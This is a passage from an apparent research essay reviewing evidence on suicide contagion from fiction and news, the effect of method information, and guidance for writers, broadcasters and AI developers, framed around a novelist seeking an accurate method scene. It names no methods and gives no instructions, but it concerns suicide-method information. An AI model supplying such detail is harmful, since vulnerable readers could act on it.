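Two years later he made the seasons central to his argument. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Seasonal changes in adolescent suicide explain controversial 13 Reasons Why findings* describes a study he published in December 2022. Weekly counts for 2013 to 2018 showed that suicides among adolescents tended to rise in spring and drop during the summer holidays. After allowing for this pattern and for longer trends, he found no evidence that the series had affected national suicide rates. The seasonal pattern is probably real, since separate research on deaths between 1990 and 2019, which suicideinfo.ca summarises, also found that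 suicides among 12- to 18-year-olds were highest during the school year.

It is less clear that the pattern explains April 2017. Both American teams had included the seasons in their models, so their forecasts should already have included a rise that comes every spring. Romer's explanation works only if those models underestimated the usual spring rise, and it is hard to reconcile with his earlier remark that he saw no seasonal cycle.

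Neither side has changed its position since. Niederkrotenthaler, Tran and colleagues (2024), in a *Letter to the Editor* that first appeared online in 2023, argued that Romer had offered no valid evidence against the earlier studies. Romer (2023), also in a *Letter to the Editor*, answered that several studies finding harm did not settle the question. He repeated that he had found no effect among girls, and that the rise among boys was almost as strong in the month before the release as in the month after.

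Romer's argument about boys is stronger than the replies to it, because none of them gives a convincing reason for the rise in March. The figure of 195 extra deaths also depends too heavily on a straight-line forecast to be reliable. An effect on girls is harder to dismiss, since one American study found a rise in deaths and the Ontario study found a rise in hospital visits, but the numbers are small. The series may well have contributed to some deaths, but the evidence does not show how many, and it would be a mistake to treat 18% as the effect of fictional suicides in general.

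### Did viewers copy the method?

If explicit scenes are dangerous because they teach a method, deaths by that method should rise. *13 Reasons Why* should have been a good test, but researchers found no such rise. The method shown in the series was too rare in American death records for Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues to analyse, and about 80 of the 94 extra deaths they found were by a different method. In the nine months after the release, fewer than five young people in Ontario died by the method shown, and hospital visits involving it did not increase significantly.

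So if the series led to suicides, viewers were probably not following what they had seen on screen. They may have identified with Hannah, or the series may have prompted some to look for information elsewhere, as the increase in web searches suggests. Either way, removing the explicit scene would not necessarily have prevented the deaths.

Two older studies suggest that some people imitate the method used in a fictional suicide. The German series *Tod eines Schülers* (*Death of a Student*), broadcast in 1981 and again in 1982, is about a young man's suicide. He dies in the first of six weekly episodes, and the rest are about why he did it. Schmidtke and Häfner (1988) counted suicides by the same method over about ten weeks in each of nine years and found an increase among young men.

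Because the network repeated the series, the researchers could look for the same pattern twice, which is rare in this field. The people who died also resembled the character in age and sex, and a general rise in suicides would not explain why they used the same method. But the researchers counted only one method, so the total may have risen or people may only have switched methods. The 2021 meta-analysis rated this study at serious risk of bias.

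The British study was about *Casualty*, a BBC drama set in a hospital emergency department. In an episode broadcast in November 1996, a character nearly dies in a suicide attempt. Hawton and colleagues (1999), writing in the *BMJ*, counted the patients who came to 49 emergency departments and psychiatric services after attempts by the same method, and compared the three weeks before the episode with the three weeks after it. They also used a questionnaire to find out whether patients had seen the programme, which hospital totals cannot show.

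Romer reports that attempts by that method rose after the broadcast among both men and women of about the character's age, and he accepts the study as evidence of contagion. He finds a case convincing when the rise comes soon after the programme, among people like the character, and if possible by a similar method. The British and German studies come closer to this standard than any study of *13 Reasons Why*.

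Even so, British dramas have not had a consistent effect. Other studies looked at an earlier *Casualty* storyline, a 1986 episode of the soap opera *EastEnders* and *The Befrienders*. In the 2021 meta-analysis, which also covered American programmes, three of the six studies of attempts found a significant rise. The 1999 *Casualty* study was one of the two that the reviewers rated more highly.

### Experiments and viewers' own accounts

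Population studies can't show which viewers a drama harms. Laboratory experiments can help, because researchers play volunteers a film and measure their mood and suicidal thoughts. Sinyor and colleagues say in their summary of these experiments that films about suicide can have a negative effect on vulnerable viewers, and that the risk depends mainly on whether viewers were already suicidal and how strongly they identify with the character. The 2021 meta-analysis also cites a film experiment from 2015 among the evidence that stories of coping with a crisis may reduce suicidal thoughts. As with news, though, a lower mood does not necessarily lead to a suicide attempt.

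Surveys about *13 Reasons Why* also suggest that viewers reacted in different ways. In one, 87 young people who had come to an American emergency department in a suicidal crisis answered questions about the series. About half had seen it, and about half of those believed it had increased their risk of suicide. That is about 20 people, who were trying to explain their own distress during a crisis.

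In larger surveys, more viewers reported benefit than harm. In a mostly Brazilian sample of about 7,000 adolescents, 24% said their mood had got worse after watching and 32% said it had improved. In another survey, of people who had liked the series on Facebook, 16.5% of those who already had suicidal thoughts had more of them after watching and 59% had fewer. Fans of a series are likely to speak well of it, so these proportions may not hold for other viewers. But 16.5% is a substantial minority of the group most at risk.

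Romer and colleagues surveyed Americans aged 18 to 29 before and after the second season. Those who watched all of it were at lower risk of suicide afterwards than those who hadn't watched, while those who stopped partway were especially likely to be at higher risk. The series may have helped those who finished and harmed those who stopped, or those who stopped may already have been getting worse. For the third season, *Investigating Viewership of Season 3 of “13 Reasons Why”* reports a partly randomised trial with adolescents. Of those asked to watch, 88% went online to talk about mental health and 92% looked for information on it, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center. These are encouraging signs of interest, but they don't measure suicidal thoughts or behaviour.

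*Towards the Influence of Media on Suicidality* (2023) reviewed 27 studies of the series and found similarly mixed results. Some studies reported less stigma and more willingness to seek help, while others reported more suicidal thoughts, self-harm and deaths. The reviewers thought the harm was mainly among vulnerable viewers, but considered the studies too limited to show that the series caused it. As with different kinds of news story, the helpful and harmful effects could partly cancel out in a national total.

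### Novels and unpublished writing

The schoolteacher is a character in a novel, and the studies of fiction provide almost no evidence about novels. Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues used search terms for books, plays and theatre as well as television and film in their meta-analysis, but all twelve studies that met their criteria were about television or streaming.

The closest thing to evidence is the book behind *13 Reasons Why*. It was on bestseller lists in the decade before the series, and its publisher reissued it in 2016. Bridge and colleagues found no clear rise in suicides among girls after the series. Their guess is that many girls had already read the book, which may have dulled the effect of the series on them. Nobody in this dispute measured whether suicides rose among the book's readers.

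A novel is also hard to study in this way. An interrupted time series works best when many people encounter something at once, as they did with *13 Reasons Why*. Of the Twitter users who posted about the series that spring, more than four-fifths first did so in April. Most novels gain readers over years, so there is no obvious date on which to look for a change. Even a successful novel may have too few readers to affect a country's suicide figures. We therefore can't infer that novels are safe from the lack of findings about them, or that they are dangerous from the findings about a streaming series.

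Population studies can't help with unpublished writing, because the effect of an answer that only the novelist reads would not be detectable in any national total. The relevant evidence would be about whether learning about a method changes what an individual at risk goes on to do.

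## Does knowing about a method change what people do?

There is good evidence that learning about a method can change which method people use. It probably also leads to some deaths that would not otherwise have happened, but that is largely an inference from what happens when a method becomes widely known or hard to obtain, and nobody has a reliable estimate of the number.

Most studies of news and drama can't separate the effect of method detail from the effect of the story, so the 30% rise in deaths by the method a celebrity used doesn't settle either claim. Better tests would be cases where people learn method detail without a story, or where they know about a method but can no longer use it.

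### How a method comes to mind

Florentine and Crane (2010), in *Suicide prevention by limiting access to methods*, distinguish between physical access to a method, which is whether someone can get hold of the means, and its "cognitive availability", which is how readily it comes to mind as something they could do. The media can increase cognitive availability by giving technical information about a method, sensationalising it, or portraying it inaccurately in a way that encourages its use.

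Their example is a method that became common in parts of East Asia but remained rare in Western countries, where the means were also available. Physical access can't explain that difference, but knowledge or culture might. *The leading methods of suicide in Taiwan, 2002-2008*, which discusses the same example, argues that people's choices also depend on which methods their society's norms and traditions make acceptable.

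Cognitive availability includes both being reminded of a method and knowing how to use it. A single word in a novel could remind a reader that a method exists, but only detail could teach someone how to use it. The accurate account the novelist wants for her schoolteacher would do both.

Marzano, Katsampa and colleagues (2021), in *Patterns and motivations for method choices in suicidal thoughts and behaviour*, surveyed 1,398 people in the UK who had thought about suicide, about half of whom had attempted it. More than nine in ten had considered a specific method, and most had considered several. About 10% said they had chosen a method after coming across it through family, friends or the media. The true share could be higher, since people don't always know where an idea came from. The researchers recruited largely through charities and online forums, so the respondents may not represent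 everyone who has been suicidal.

### A how-to book and the deaths that followed

In March 1991, an American group that campaigned for voluntary euthanasia published a book of instructions for terminally ill people, and it became a bestseller. Its publication was close to a natural experiment on the effect of method detail, because the book gave readers practical advice rather than news of a death.

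Marzuk, Tardiff and colleagues (1993), writing in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared suicides in New York City in the year before the book's publication and the year after. Deaths by one of the methods in the book rose substantially. Deaths by another method it recommended did not, and neither did the total number of suicides.

The researchers also examined 144 deaths by the kinds of method the book described, looking for signs that the person had used it. In 15 cases, either a copy was at the scene or the person had modelled a suicide note on an example in the book, though others may have read it without leaving such evidence. Six of the 15 people showed no evidence of serious physical illness, so the book had reached people it was not written for.

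A national follow-up found similar results. Marzuk, Tardiff and Leon (1994), in the *American Journal of Psychiatry*, reported that deaths by one of the book's methods rose 31%, from 334 in 1990 to 437 in 1991. Deaths by the other rose 5%, from 3,143 to 3,314. Suicides by other methods, and suicides overall, did not change.

Both people who worry about method detail and people who expect substitution can cite these results. The instructions apparently changed what some readers did, but the total number of suicides stayed the same, as it would if those readers would have died anyway by another method. Pirkis, reviewing the two studies, similarly concludes that the book influenced the choice of method but that it is unclear whether it led anyone to suicide who would not otherwise have died.

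The unchanged total is weaker evidence for substitution than it looks. The two increases add up to 274 deaths. Even in 1965, more than 1,700 Americans died by suicide in a single month, so 274 deaths over a year would be a small part of the national total. If half of them were additional deaths, ordinary year-to-year variation could easily hide them. New York's total was much smaller, but researchers could also connect far fewer deaths there with the book.

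The book's author also argued that people with terminal illnesses often died with a relative or friend present who then removed the evidence, so the coroner recorded the illness as the cause. If he was right, the figures exaggerate the share of these deaths that involved mental illness and miss some of the deaths that followed the book's instructions.

Two case reports in the same review describe people who sought method information, with different outcomes. A pregnant 30-year-old woman who was out of work and about to lose her home went to some trouble to get the book. She couldn't obtain what it called for, used a different method and survived. She later told doctors that she felt much better and was hopeful about the future. A man in a psychiatric facility tried to order the book through the library. The librarian told the clinical staff, who found that he was suicidal and treated him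 successfully.

### What the Toronto reports show about detail

*Is the narrative the message?* grouped the 6,367 Toronto newspaper reports by the kind of story they told. Members of the same team had earlier tested individual features of those reports. For each report, they compared the number of suicides in the week from publication with the number in an earlier week, and asked which features made a rise more likely.

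Reports with the method in the headline had 41% higher odds of being followed by a rise in suicides (95% confidence interval 7% to 86%). The largest association was with a message about suicide rather than a method. Reports that called a suicide inevitable had about twice the odds, though there were only 44 of them and the confidence interval is wide.

Describing a method in detail seemed to make little difference beyond mentioning it. Before adjustment for other features, the odds of a rise were 11% higher for reports that mentioned the method anywhere in the text, and 13% higher for the 812 that described it in detail, though the second figure was not statistically significant. This is one of the few direct comparisons, and it does not support the idea that a detailed news report is much worse than a brief one. But what counts as detail in a newspaper may fall well short of instructions,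 and the study provides little evidence about an account written to satisfy a doctor.

Suicides also tended to rise after reports of some methods and fall after reports of others. The researchers suggest that some methods are less often fatal when people copy them, and that descriptions of others may deter readers.

All these associations are less certain than their intervals suggest. Toronto had four or five suicides a week, and the newspapers published more than four of these reports a day. Reports from the same day therefore shared the same outcome, but the analysis counted each one separately. The researchers also tested dozens of features, so a few would probably have looked important by chance.

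### How new methods spread

Information about a method should matter most when few people have it. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2013), in *PLOS ONE*, studied a method that was almost unknown in Taiwan in 1998 but accounted for more than 30% of the island's suicides by 2010. They counted reports in two leading newspapers from 1998 to 2002 and compared them with the number of deaths the next day.

Each report about the new method was followed by a 16% rise in deaths by that method (95% confidence interval 7% to 26%). The 5,253 reports about other methods were not followed by a similar rise. One explanation is that readers already knew about the other methods, so they learned nothing new from another report. This explanation is incomplete, because deaths by the same method rise after celebrity suicides even when researchers exclude newly emerging methods.

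Newspapers were also responding to the deaths. Each death by the new method was followed by a 31% rise in reports about it, compared with 4% for other methods, so reports and deaths may have increased each other. Coverage peaked in February 2002, four months before deaths did, which supports an effect of reporting. Deaths then stayed high although coverage had fallen. Chen and colleagues conclude that use of a method can sustain itself once people know about it. However, they did not code the content of the reports, so they can't show whether readers responded to detail or to learning that the method existed.

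A new method could spread without raising the total number of suicides if people switched to it from other methods. In *Suicide epidemics*, Thomas, Chang and Gunnell (2011) examined three periods when use of a new method grew quickly.

| Place and period | All suicides, men | Other methods, men | All suicides, women | Other methods, women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| England and Wales, 1919–1935 | +29% | −4% | +61% | +8% |
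| England and Wales, 1975–1992 | +23% | −8% | −46% | −53% |
| Taiwan, 1999–2006 | +71% | +16% | +52% | +13% |

If men had only been switching methods, suicides by other methods should have fallen by as much as suicides by the new one rose. In the first period, suicides by the new method rose by 7.4 per 100,000 men, while those by other methods fell by 0.9. In the second, suicides by the new method rose by 3.7 and those by other methods again fell by 0.9. On these figures, switching accounts for about an eighth of the increase in the first period and about a quarter in the second.

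But the figures don't show what would have happened without the new methods. In Taiwan, suicides had been rising since 1992, seven years before the new method caught on, and the country was also in a recession. Women in England and Wales hardly used the second method, and their suicide rate nearly halved for other reasons. Thomas and colleagues estimate that 200 to 300 people a year might have lived if each method had not caught on, but they assume that 30% of the deaths would not otherwise have happened, a percentage taken from research on what happens when a method disappears.

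### Why the choice of method matters

Means restriction, which prevents suicide by making a method harder to obtain or use, provides better evidence on whether people switch to another method, because the change in access is often unrelated to how distressed people are. In England and Wales, suicides fell by about 30% after one common method became unavailable in the 1950s and 1960s. Barber and Miller's *Reducing a suicidal person's access to lethal means of suicide* reports falls of as much as 30% to 50% associated with restriction in other countries.

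Some people do switch methods, but many apparently don't. When deaths by one type of method fell in Taiwan, a study found no general shift to others. One reason is that a suicidal crisis can be short. According to *Suicide and Youth*, people thinking about suicide are usually ambivalent, and those who act often do so impulsively in response to a sudden stress, especially if they are young. Any obstacle at that point may give the crisis time to pass.

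The British survey fits this account. Accessibility was mentioned by 23% of people when explaining why they had considered a method, and by 44% when explaining why they had used one in an attempt. When explaining an attempt, people were also twice as likely to mention impulse (12% against 6%) and half as likely to mention how effective they thought the method was. However, the survey could include only people who were still alive, and people who die may choose differently.

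Those who do switch may still survive, because methods differ in how often they kill. *Shifting Distribution and Lethality Profile of Suicide Methods in Türkiye* cites a meta-analysis of 34 studies in which the share of attempts that ended in death ranged from about 90% for one method to 4% for another. *An analysis of secular trends in method-specific suicides in Japan, 1950–1975* says that when access to a method is restricted, some people switch to another, but those who turn to a less lethal one are more likely to survive.

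The same reasoning applies in reverse when someone learns about a more lethal method. Suppose 1,000 people attempt suicide by a method that kills 5% of those who use it, so 50 die. If 20 of them had instead learned of and used a method that kills 60%, 12 of those 20 would die, along with 49 of the other 980. Deaths would rise from 50 to 61 with the same number of attempts, so information about a method can increase deaths even if it never gives anyone the idea of suicide.

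Withholding information is weaker than removing the means, which creates a practical obstacle. Somebody who is refused information by one source may already know it or may ask elsewhere. Florentine and Crane think that limiting access to both information and means can prevent suicides when people are unlikely to switch to another method, if they also get psychological and social help. *Controlling Access to Suicide Means* adds that restriction may work especially well when a method is popular, highly lethal, widely available and hard to replace. The evidence for both judgements is mostly about physical access.

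### What people do when they search online

Interviews show how people use method information they have looked for. Biddle, Derges and colleagues interviewed 33 people in the UK who had used the internet in connection with suicide or self-harm for *Using the internet for suicide-related purposes* (2018). The interviews took place between 2014 and 2016. Thirteen participants were young adults from the long-running British study that Mars and colleagues also used, and 20 were patients who had come to hospital after harming themselves.

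The young adults mostly browsed, trying to understand their feelings or find others who shared them. They moved between offers of help, personal stories and material about methods, often without remembering how they had got there. About half saw information on methods, usually at a superficial level.

Three-quarters of the hospital patients had searched with a purpose, which they described as research. Their searches became more specific as they became more intent on dying, and often followed an earlier attempt made without research. They checked sources against each other and increasingly preferred factual material to other people's accounts. Many deliberately avoided offers of help. For many, what they found shaped a later attempt.

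Information sometimes deterred patients instead. Some ruled out a method after learning that it was risky or unpleasant, and some avoided personal accounts because these made suicide feel too real and weakened their resolve. Deterring someone from one method doesn't necessarily make them safer if they then look for another.

*Online harms?*, the UK study of young people who died by suicide, included 68 who had searched for methods. Records for only 33 of them show whether they died by a method they had searched for; 21 did, and 12 died by a different one. This is consistent with the interviews, but some of the 21 may have decided on the method before they searched.

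Researchers don't know how often such searches play a part in suicides. In a study that Pirkis describes, only nine of 593 British coroners' reports on suicides in 2005 mentioned the internet. A later national inquiry, which Biddle and colleagues cite, found suicide-related internet use in 26% of deaths among people under 20. More people were online by then, and the inquiry covered a younger group and may have counted more kinds of use. Comparisons of national search volumes with suicide rates have given inconsistent results. In Japan, searches for one new method preceded a rise in suicides among people in their twenties and thirties, but a study of the United States and three European countries found that searches about suicide did not predict suicide rates.

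Searching can also begin weeks before a crisis. *Internet Search Activity of Young People With Mood Disorders Who Are Hospitalized* examined the search histories of 43 young people in hospital for suicidal thoughts or behaviour. Of the 27 who had made suicide-related searches, 14 had made all of them at least four weeks before admission. This complicates the argument that relies on crises being short, because a person can learn about a method during a calmer period and remember it in a later crisis. An assistant's answer that seems harmless at the time may therefore become harmful later.

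### Is the information available anyway?

A common objection to withholding method detail is that anyone can find it elsewhere, and the interviews partly support this. Many of the hospital patients found what they wanted without a chatbot, often in ordinary factual sources not written for suicidal readers. In a smaller study of survivors of nearly fatal attempts, the eight who had used information from the internet had also found it in professional, general-knowledge and news sources. These sources remain available when an assistant refuses to answer, so one refusal must have much less effect than making a method unavailable.

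But the patients' accounts also show that using available information can take a good deal of work. The patients had to know what to search for, decide which sources to trust, reconcile what those sources said and apply the result to their own circumstances. Along the way, they came across material that put them off, and offers of help that some of them had to make an effort to ignore. An assistant that gave a tailored answer would do this work for them, and could leave out everything that might have made them stop. It could also answer follow-up questions.

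How much difference this makes probably depends on the person. It would save some time for someone who is determined and good at searching, but someone who is ambivalent, like most of the young adults in the study, might never have put the information together otherwise. The same may be true of the novelist. If she asks for accuracy and gets it, then on a bad night she already has usable instructions that she might not have gone looking for.

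A conversation could help as well. One of the young adults opened a page that seemed to offer methods, found a sincere request not to go through with it, stopped searching and went to sleep. A hospital patient who reached a similar page dismissed it and carried on. An assistant can respond to what a person has said, which a web page can't, so it might get through to somebody who would ignore a link. But a refusal might equally send that person back to a search engine.

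These are inferences from interviews about how people used search engines. The interviews ended in 2016, years before ChatGPT existed. They show what an assistant could make easier, but not how many more people would attempt suicide or die as a result.

### Self-injury

There is much less evidence on whether method detail affects non-suicidal self-injury. Suicide researchers can count deaths, but many people who injure themselves never see a doctor, so hospital records miss them. The reason for the behaviour also differs. If people injure themselves mainly to manage emotion, seeing that others cope this way could matter more than learning how they do it.

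Exposure to such material is common. Nearly a quarter of the 21-year-olds whom Mars and colleagues surveyed had come across information about suicide or self-harm online, looked for it or discussed their own feelings there. Some of what people find is supportive. When a picture of self-injury circulated widely on Chinese social media in 2011, about 37% of nearly 6,000 responses offered support or help and another 20% only passed the picture on, according to a study that Pirkis describes.

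One young adult in Biddle and colleagues' interviews had gone online to understand why they were injuring themselves, and was at first delighted by how much information there was. The participant then found people encouraging one another and recommending ways to self-harm. Later, the participant set up an anonymous account, posting quotations at first and then pictures of self-harm. The account gained followers, which the participant found addictive, and it was eventually shut down. In this case, encouragement and an audience seem to have mattered at least as much as instructions.

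Method detail in a scene about self-injury could still lead someone to a worse injury than they intended. People don't all use the same method each time. A review that Marzano and colleagues cite, which also counts suicide attempts, found that a third of people changed method between one episode and the next, as did more than 40% of those who went on to die by suicide.

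## What does public-health guidance tell writers to leave out?

Public-health guidance consistently tells writers to leave out method detail. Some of it also tells them not to name the method or even let the audience work it out. The guidance doesn't tell them to avoid suicide as a subject. Every guideline below would allow most of the chapter about the schoolteacher but rule out the medically accurate account of his death.

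### Advice for film, television and the stage

The most direct international guidance on fiction is a resource the World Health Organization published in 2019 for filmmakers and others working on stage and screen. It advises against depicting the act or method of suicide, and against having another character describe the method. A script that cuts away before the death but has a neighbour explain how it happened would still go against this advice.

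The organisation also encourages writers to create characters who show resilience and seek help, to present the causes of suicide as complex, and to consult experts.

American organisations had already written national recommendations for news, according to SPRC's *Depicting Suicide* (2019). The National Action Alliance for Suicide Prevention's *National Recommendations for Depicting Suicide* (2019), which suicide prevention experts wrote with people from the entertainment industry, then gave similar advice for entertainment. In Australia, Mindframe, a national programme that advises the media on suicide, publishes a *Quick reference guide for depicting suicide on stage and screen*. The American Foundation for Suicide Prevention (AFSP), a charity, addresses a wider group that includes poets and musicians in its *Tools and tips for safe suicide representation in entertainment media*.

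Two of the main guides for journalists are WHO's 2023 resource and Samaritans' *Media Guidelines for Reporting Suicide*, published in June 2026. WHO says that its resource does not cover issues specific to films and plays, but that the core principles apply to both.

### How much about the method is too much?

| Guidance | Who it is for | Advice on method |
|---|---|---|
| World Health Organization, 2019 | Film, television and stage | Don't depict the act or method, or have another character describe it |
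| National Action Alliance for Suicide Prevention | Entertainment industry | Don't show or describe details of the method |
| Mindframe | Stage and screen | Remove everything from which the audience could infer the method |
| American Foundation for Suicide Prevention | Creative artists of all kinds | Don't show an attempt or death on screen, or include method details |
| WHO, 2023 | Journalists | Don't describe the method; if an editor decides to include it, mention it once, in general terms |
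| Samaritans, 2026 | Journalists and programme makers | Avoid even naming the method |

All six guidelines rule out detail that someone could act on, but they differ on whether a writer may name or imply a method. The American recommendations warn against detailed depictions but leave writers room to name the method in a word. Samaritans advises journalists against even a short phrase naming the method, because it can make readers more aware of the method and make it seem more effective. Mindframe is the strictest and asks creators to check images, props, sound and text for anything that reveals the method.

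The research doesn't show which of these limits is right. The Toronto newspaper study, for example, found little difference between reports that mentioned a method and reports that described one in detail. A reader who only infers the schoolteacher's method learns nothing about how to use it, though the scene may still bring the method to mind. Mindframe's rule is therefore best understood as a precaution.

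Unusual methods call for particular care. WHO warns journalists that an unusual method may make a death seem more newsworthy, but that reporting it may lead others to try it. The warning fits the evidence from Taiwan on how a new method spread. A novelist might similarly be drawn to an unusual death because it would seem original.

According to Samaritans, even a report about someone who survived an attempt and recovered can lead to imitation if it mentions the method or location. Samaritans also advises never describing a method as quick, easy, painless or effective. A novelist could break that rule without giving any instructions, for example by having a doctor reassure the teacher's daughter that her father felt nothing.

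### What the guidance leaves for the story

The recommendations leave a lot to write about. The National Action Alliance for Suicide Prevention suggests showing how bereaved people grieve and heal, and estimates that each suicide leaves behind 135 people who knew the person. The phone call to the teacher's daughter and the winter that follows fit this advice. The Alliance also suggests including characters who keep someone safe until a crisis passes, and these can be neighbours, colleagues or strangers as well as professionals.

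The same recommendations encourage stories about people who have suicidal thoughts and live, partly because most such people do live. About 90% of people who attempt suicide do not go on to die by suicide. Mindframe asks writers to consider how a story could show survival or coping, and not to present suicide as the logical or inevitable result of events. The American Foundation for Suicide Prevention says it wants artists to feel free to tell any story, in any tone or style, as long as they do it safely.

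### Do helpline numbers and warnings make a story safe?

The World Health Organization cautions in its 2019 resource that neither a warning at the front nor a helpline number at the back protects people from the harmful effects of an accurate account of a method.

Most guidance still recommends including details of support. In 2023 WHO advised journalists to put them at the end of a story or, better, at the beginning, and to list only a few services because a long list can be overwhelming. Samaritans says that helpline details could save lives, and that a warning can help vulnerable people decide whether to read on. Mindframe notes that people may share a trailer without its text description and that a streaming service may skip the credits, so viewers may never see a helpline number placed in either.

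Mindframe's *Quick reference guide for inclusion of content warnings and advice* (2026) describes the research on warnings as mixed, with few studies on suicide. Mindframe still recommends warnings. In a 2024 survey by Everymind, which runs Mindframe, people with experience of suicide said the media should include them. But the guide states that content advice does not prevent harm.

A helpline number can be useful, but it does not make a description of a method safe. Calls to the American crisis line rose when Logic's song was getting the most attention, but the song was about calling the line and described no method. Many of the hospital patients whom Biddle and colleagues interviewed had deliberately avoided offers of help while they searched for methods. A reader doing the same could ignore the number and still use the description.

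### Novels, drafts and AI-generated text

The charity Samaritans developed its *Guidance for depictions of suicide and self-harm in literature* for writers and publishers of fiction and non-fiction, in consultation with the Society of Authors, a British writers' organisation. The novelist Nicola Morgan, who advised on it, summarises its message on method as "the more detail, the more risk" in her blog post *Guidelines for writing about suicide or self-harm* (Morgan, 2020). Samaritans' companion page for scriptwriters and producers, *Guidance for covering suicide and self-harm in drama*, warns that audiences can identify strongly with a suicidal character.

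The guidance gives less attention to unpublished work. Mindframe offers free reviews of scripts, storyboards and draft productions. It also recommends putting content advice on shooting scripts, recognising that a text can affect the people working on it before it has an audience. But the review service is meant to make the finished production safer, so it would not help a novelist who asked for method detail, kept it in her notes and later became suicidal.

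The guidance for writers and journalists does not yet cover AI-generated text either. The literature guidance predates ChatGPT, and the June 2026 edition of the Samaritans' media guidelines does not mention AI. The American Foundation for Suicide Prevention opened an online Safe Storytelling Studio in March 2026, but its *Digital Studio Helps Journalism, Entertainment and Social Media Sectors Drive Safe Storytelling* (2026) describes the studio as a resource for the entertainment industry, journalists and social media creators.

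Other organisations have written advice for AI developers. *The Use of Artificial Intelligence in Suicide Prevention and Mental Health Support*, a tip sheet from UMass Chan Medical School (Harris, Goodman and colleagues, 2026), recommends that AI systems offer support to people who ask about methods, with safeguards against reinforcing suicidal thoughts or plans. It also suggests a permanent link to mental health resources, so that people can find help without mentioning suicide first.

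The Jed Foundation, an American charity for young people's mental health, addresses fictional frames more directly. Its *Open Letter to the AI and Technology Industry* calls on companies that build or deploy AI for young people not to let their systems share information about methods of self-harm or suicide, or take part in role play or hypotheticals that involve them. On a strict reading, this would prevent an assistant from writing a scene that merely names a method, which is a stricter limit than the American recommendations set for screenwriters. The letter sets out principles and doesn't test whether a fictional frame changes the risk.

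### Does following the guidance prevent suicides?

The best-known evidence comes from Vienna, where a sharp rise in suicides by one method led Austrian suicide prevention experts to give journalists guidelines for reporting them in 1987. Etzersdorfer, Sonneck and colleagues compared the periods before and after the guidelines. According to WHO's summary of their findings, sensational reporting decreased, suicides by that method fell by 75%, and all suicides in the city fell by 20%.

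The 75% fall is what we would expect if dramatic reports had been encouraging people to copy the method. But this was a before-and-after comparison in one city, and numbers that have just risen sharply often fall again without any intervention. The 20% fall in all suicides is harder to attribute to the guidelines. A 75% fall in deaths by one method would reduce the total by 20% only if that method had accounted for about 27% of all suicides, and it was far less common than that. Less dramatic reporting of other suicides may have contributed, but so may something unrelated to the press.

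A later study, Niederkrotenthaler and Sonneck (2007), used an interrupted time series to examine what happened as experts repeatedly distributed the guidelines across Austria. Reporting improved and the national suicide rate fell, most clearly in regions where the media had cooperated closely. This regional difference is useful evidence that the guidelines helped, because a general improvement in the economy or in psychiatric care wouldn't obviously follow the same pattern.

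WHO also cites studies from Australia, Canada, Hong Kong, Germany and Switzerland in which guidelines were associated with better reporting when journalists put them into practice. This is encouraging, but better reporting doesn't necessarily mean fewer deaths. The guidance for novelists and screenwriters does not seem to have had a comparable test.

Many journalists don't follow the guidelines on reporting suicide. The journalism researchers Ann Luce and Sallyanne Duncan analysed 159 stories about suicide in British national and regional publications. According to Journo Resources, they found that 55% were sensationalised, 25% gave implicit detail about the method, and 23% gave enough detail for a reader to follow. Of these stories, 60% gave no helpline information. Luce says journalists don't intend to hurt anyone, but they work to deadlines, and some forget the guidelines or have never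 heard of them.

Compliance is a problem elsewhere too. Mindframe's *Impact report* (2025) records 207 contacts with Australian media outlets between January and June 2025 about articles that did not follow its guidelines. That number doesn't measure how common such articles are, since it depends on what the public reports and how many stories outlets publish. Geegan and Rhein's *Co-Creating Safe Suicide Reporting Guidelines with Journalists* (2026) also describes compliance as uneven and examines why journalists in Kentucky depart from the advice.

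### Does the guidance restrict serious fiction?

The Society of Authors was uneasy when Samaritans proposed guidance for books. Its *Safe and informed* explains that the Society never tells writers what to write or how to write it. The Society thought news plainly needed rules, because millions of people may read about a real person's suicide within hours or days of the death, but it found the case for rules about novels less obvious. Morgan shared the concern and feared that overly prescriptive guidance would alienate writers who felt they had to tell a story the way it needed to be told.

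They responded by helping to shape the guidance. Its stated aim is not to deter writers from the subject, and writers can decide what to do with the advice. Morgan insisted that it cite research for its warnings, so that writers could see the reasons. Samaritans had to leave some studies out of the online version because they contained potentially harmful details. Morgan answers the charge that the advice makes stories less truthful by saying that there may be 20 suicide attempts for every death, so a character who survives is more realistic. But she accepts that a writer may have a good creative reason to portray a death.

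Citing research doesn't fully answer the objection, because most of that research is about news. WHO's 2023 resource also repeats the story that a series of suicides followed Goethe's novel, though there is little good evidence for it.

The objection is weaker for the advice on method than for the rest of the guidance. If someone can act on an accurate account, it matters little whether they found it in a newspaper or a novel. The best evidence that instructions influence the choice of method comes from a how-to book, whose influence didn't depend on a celebrity or a news event. Most stories also lose very little when the instructions are left out.

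Following the advice about meaning and language could weaken a story more than leaving out details of the method. Some tragedies depend on the reader's sense that the ending was inevitable, an impression Mindframe asks writers to avoid. Samaritans discourages the phrase "commit suicide", but the teacher's elderly brother might well use it, and correcting him could make the dialogue sound false. A novelist has better grounds for departing from this advice, though nobody has measured the risk of doing so. In the Toronto study, the message that a suicide was inevitable was more strongly associated with later deaths than any detail about the method.

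Too much caution could also do harm by discouraging writers from addressing the subject. *New resources designed to prevent cruel and inaccurate representation of self-harm* (2022) describes advice from experts and campaigners on portraying self-harm in literature. It suggests that such portrayals are rare, perhaps because writers are anxious about attempting them, and that more thoughtful ones could help people feel less alone. The advice does not set out one correct way to write about self-harm, because the experience and its meaning can differ from person to person.

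## How do novelists, broadcasters and publishers handle method in practice?

The rules on showing how a character dies are strictest in television and loosest in fiction published online. British broadcasters need a good reason to include any method, whereas film classifiers mostly decide who is old enough to watch. Large publishers don't appear to have public rules on method in novels. If the novelist wanted to print a medically accurate account of the schoolteacher's death, she and her editor would decide.

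### Television, radio and newspapers

The main British rule is in the harm and offence section of the broadcasting regulator's code, Ofcom's *Section two* (2021). Under this rule, programmes must not include methods of suicide and self-harm "except where they are editorially justified and are also justified by the context".

A broadcaster therefore has to pass two tests. The first is that including the method must be "editorially justified". This part of the code doesn't define the term, but the natural reading is that there must be a reason within the programme for including the method. Second, the broadcaster has to show that the method is acceptable in that programme, on that channel and at that hour. Context also includes the likely size and expectations of the audience, how much viewers know in advance, and the effect on people who come across the material without expecting it.

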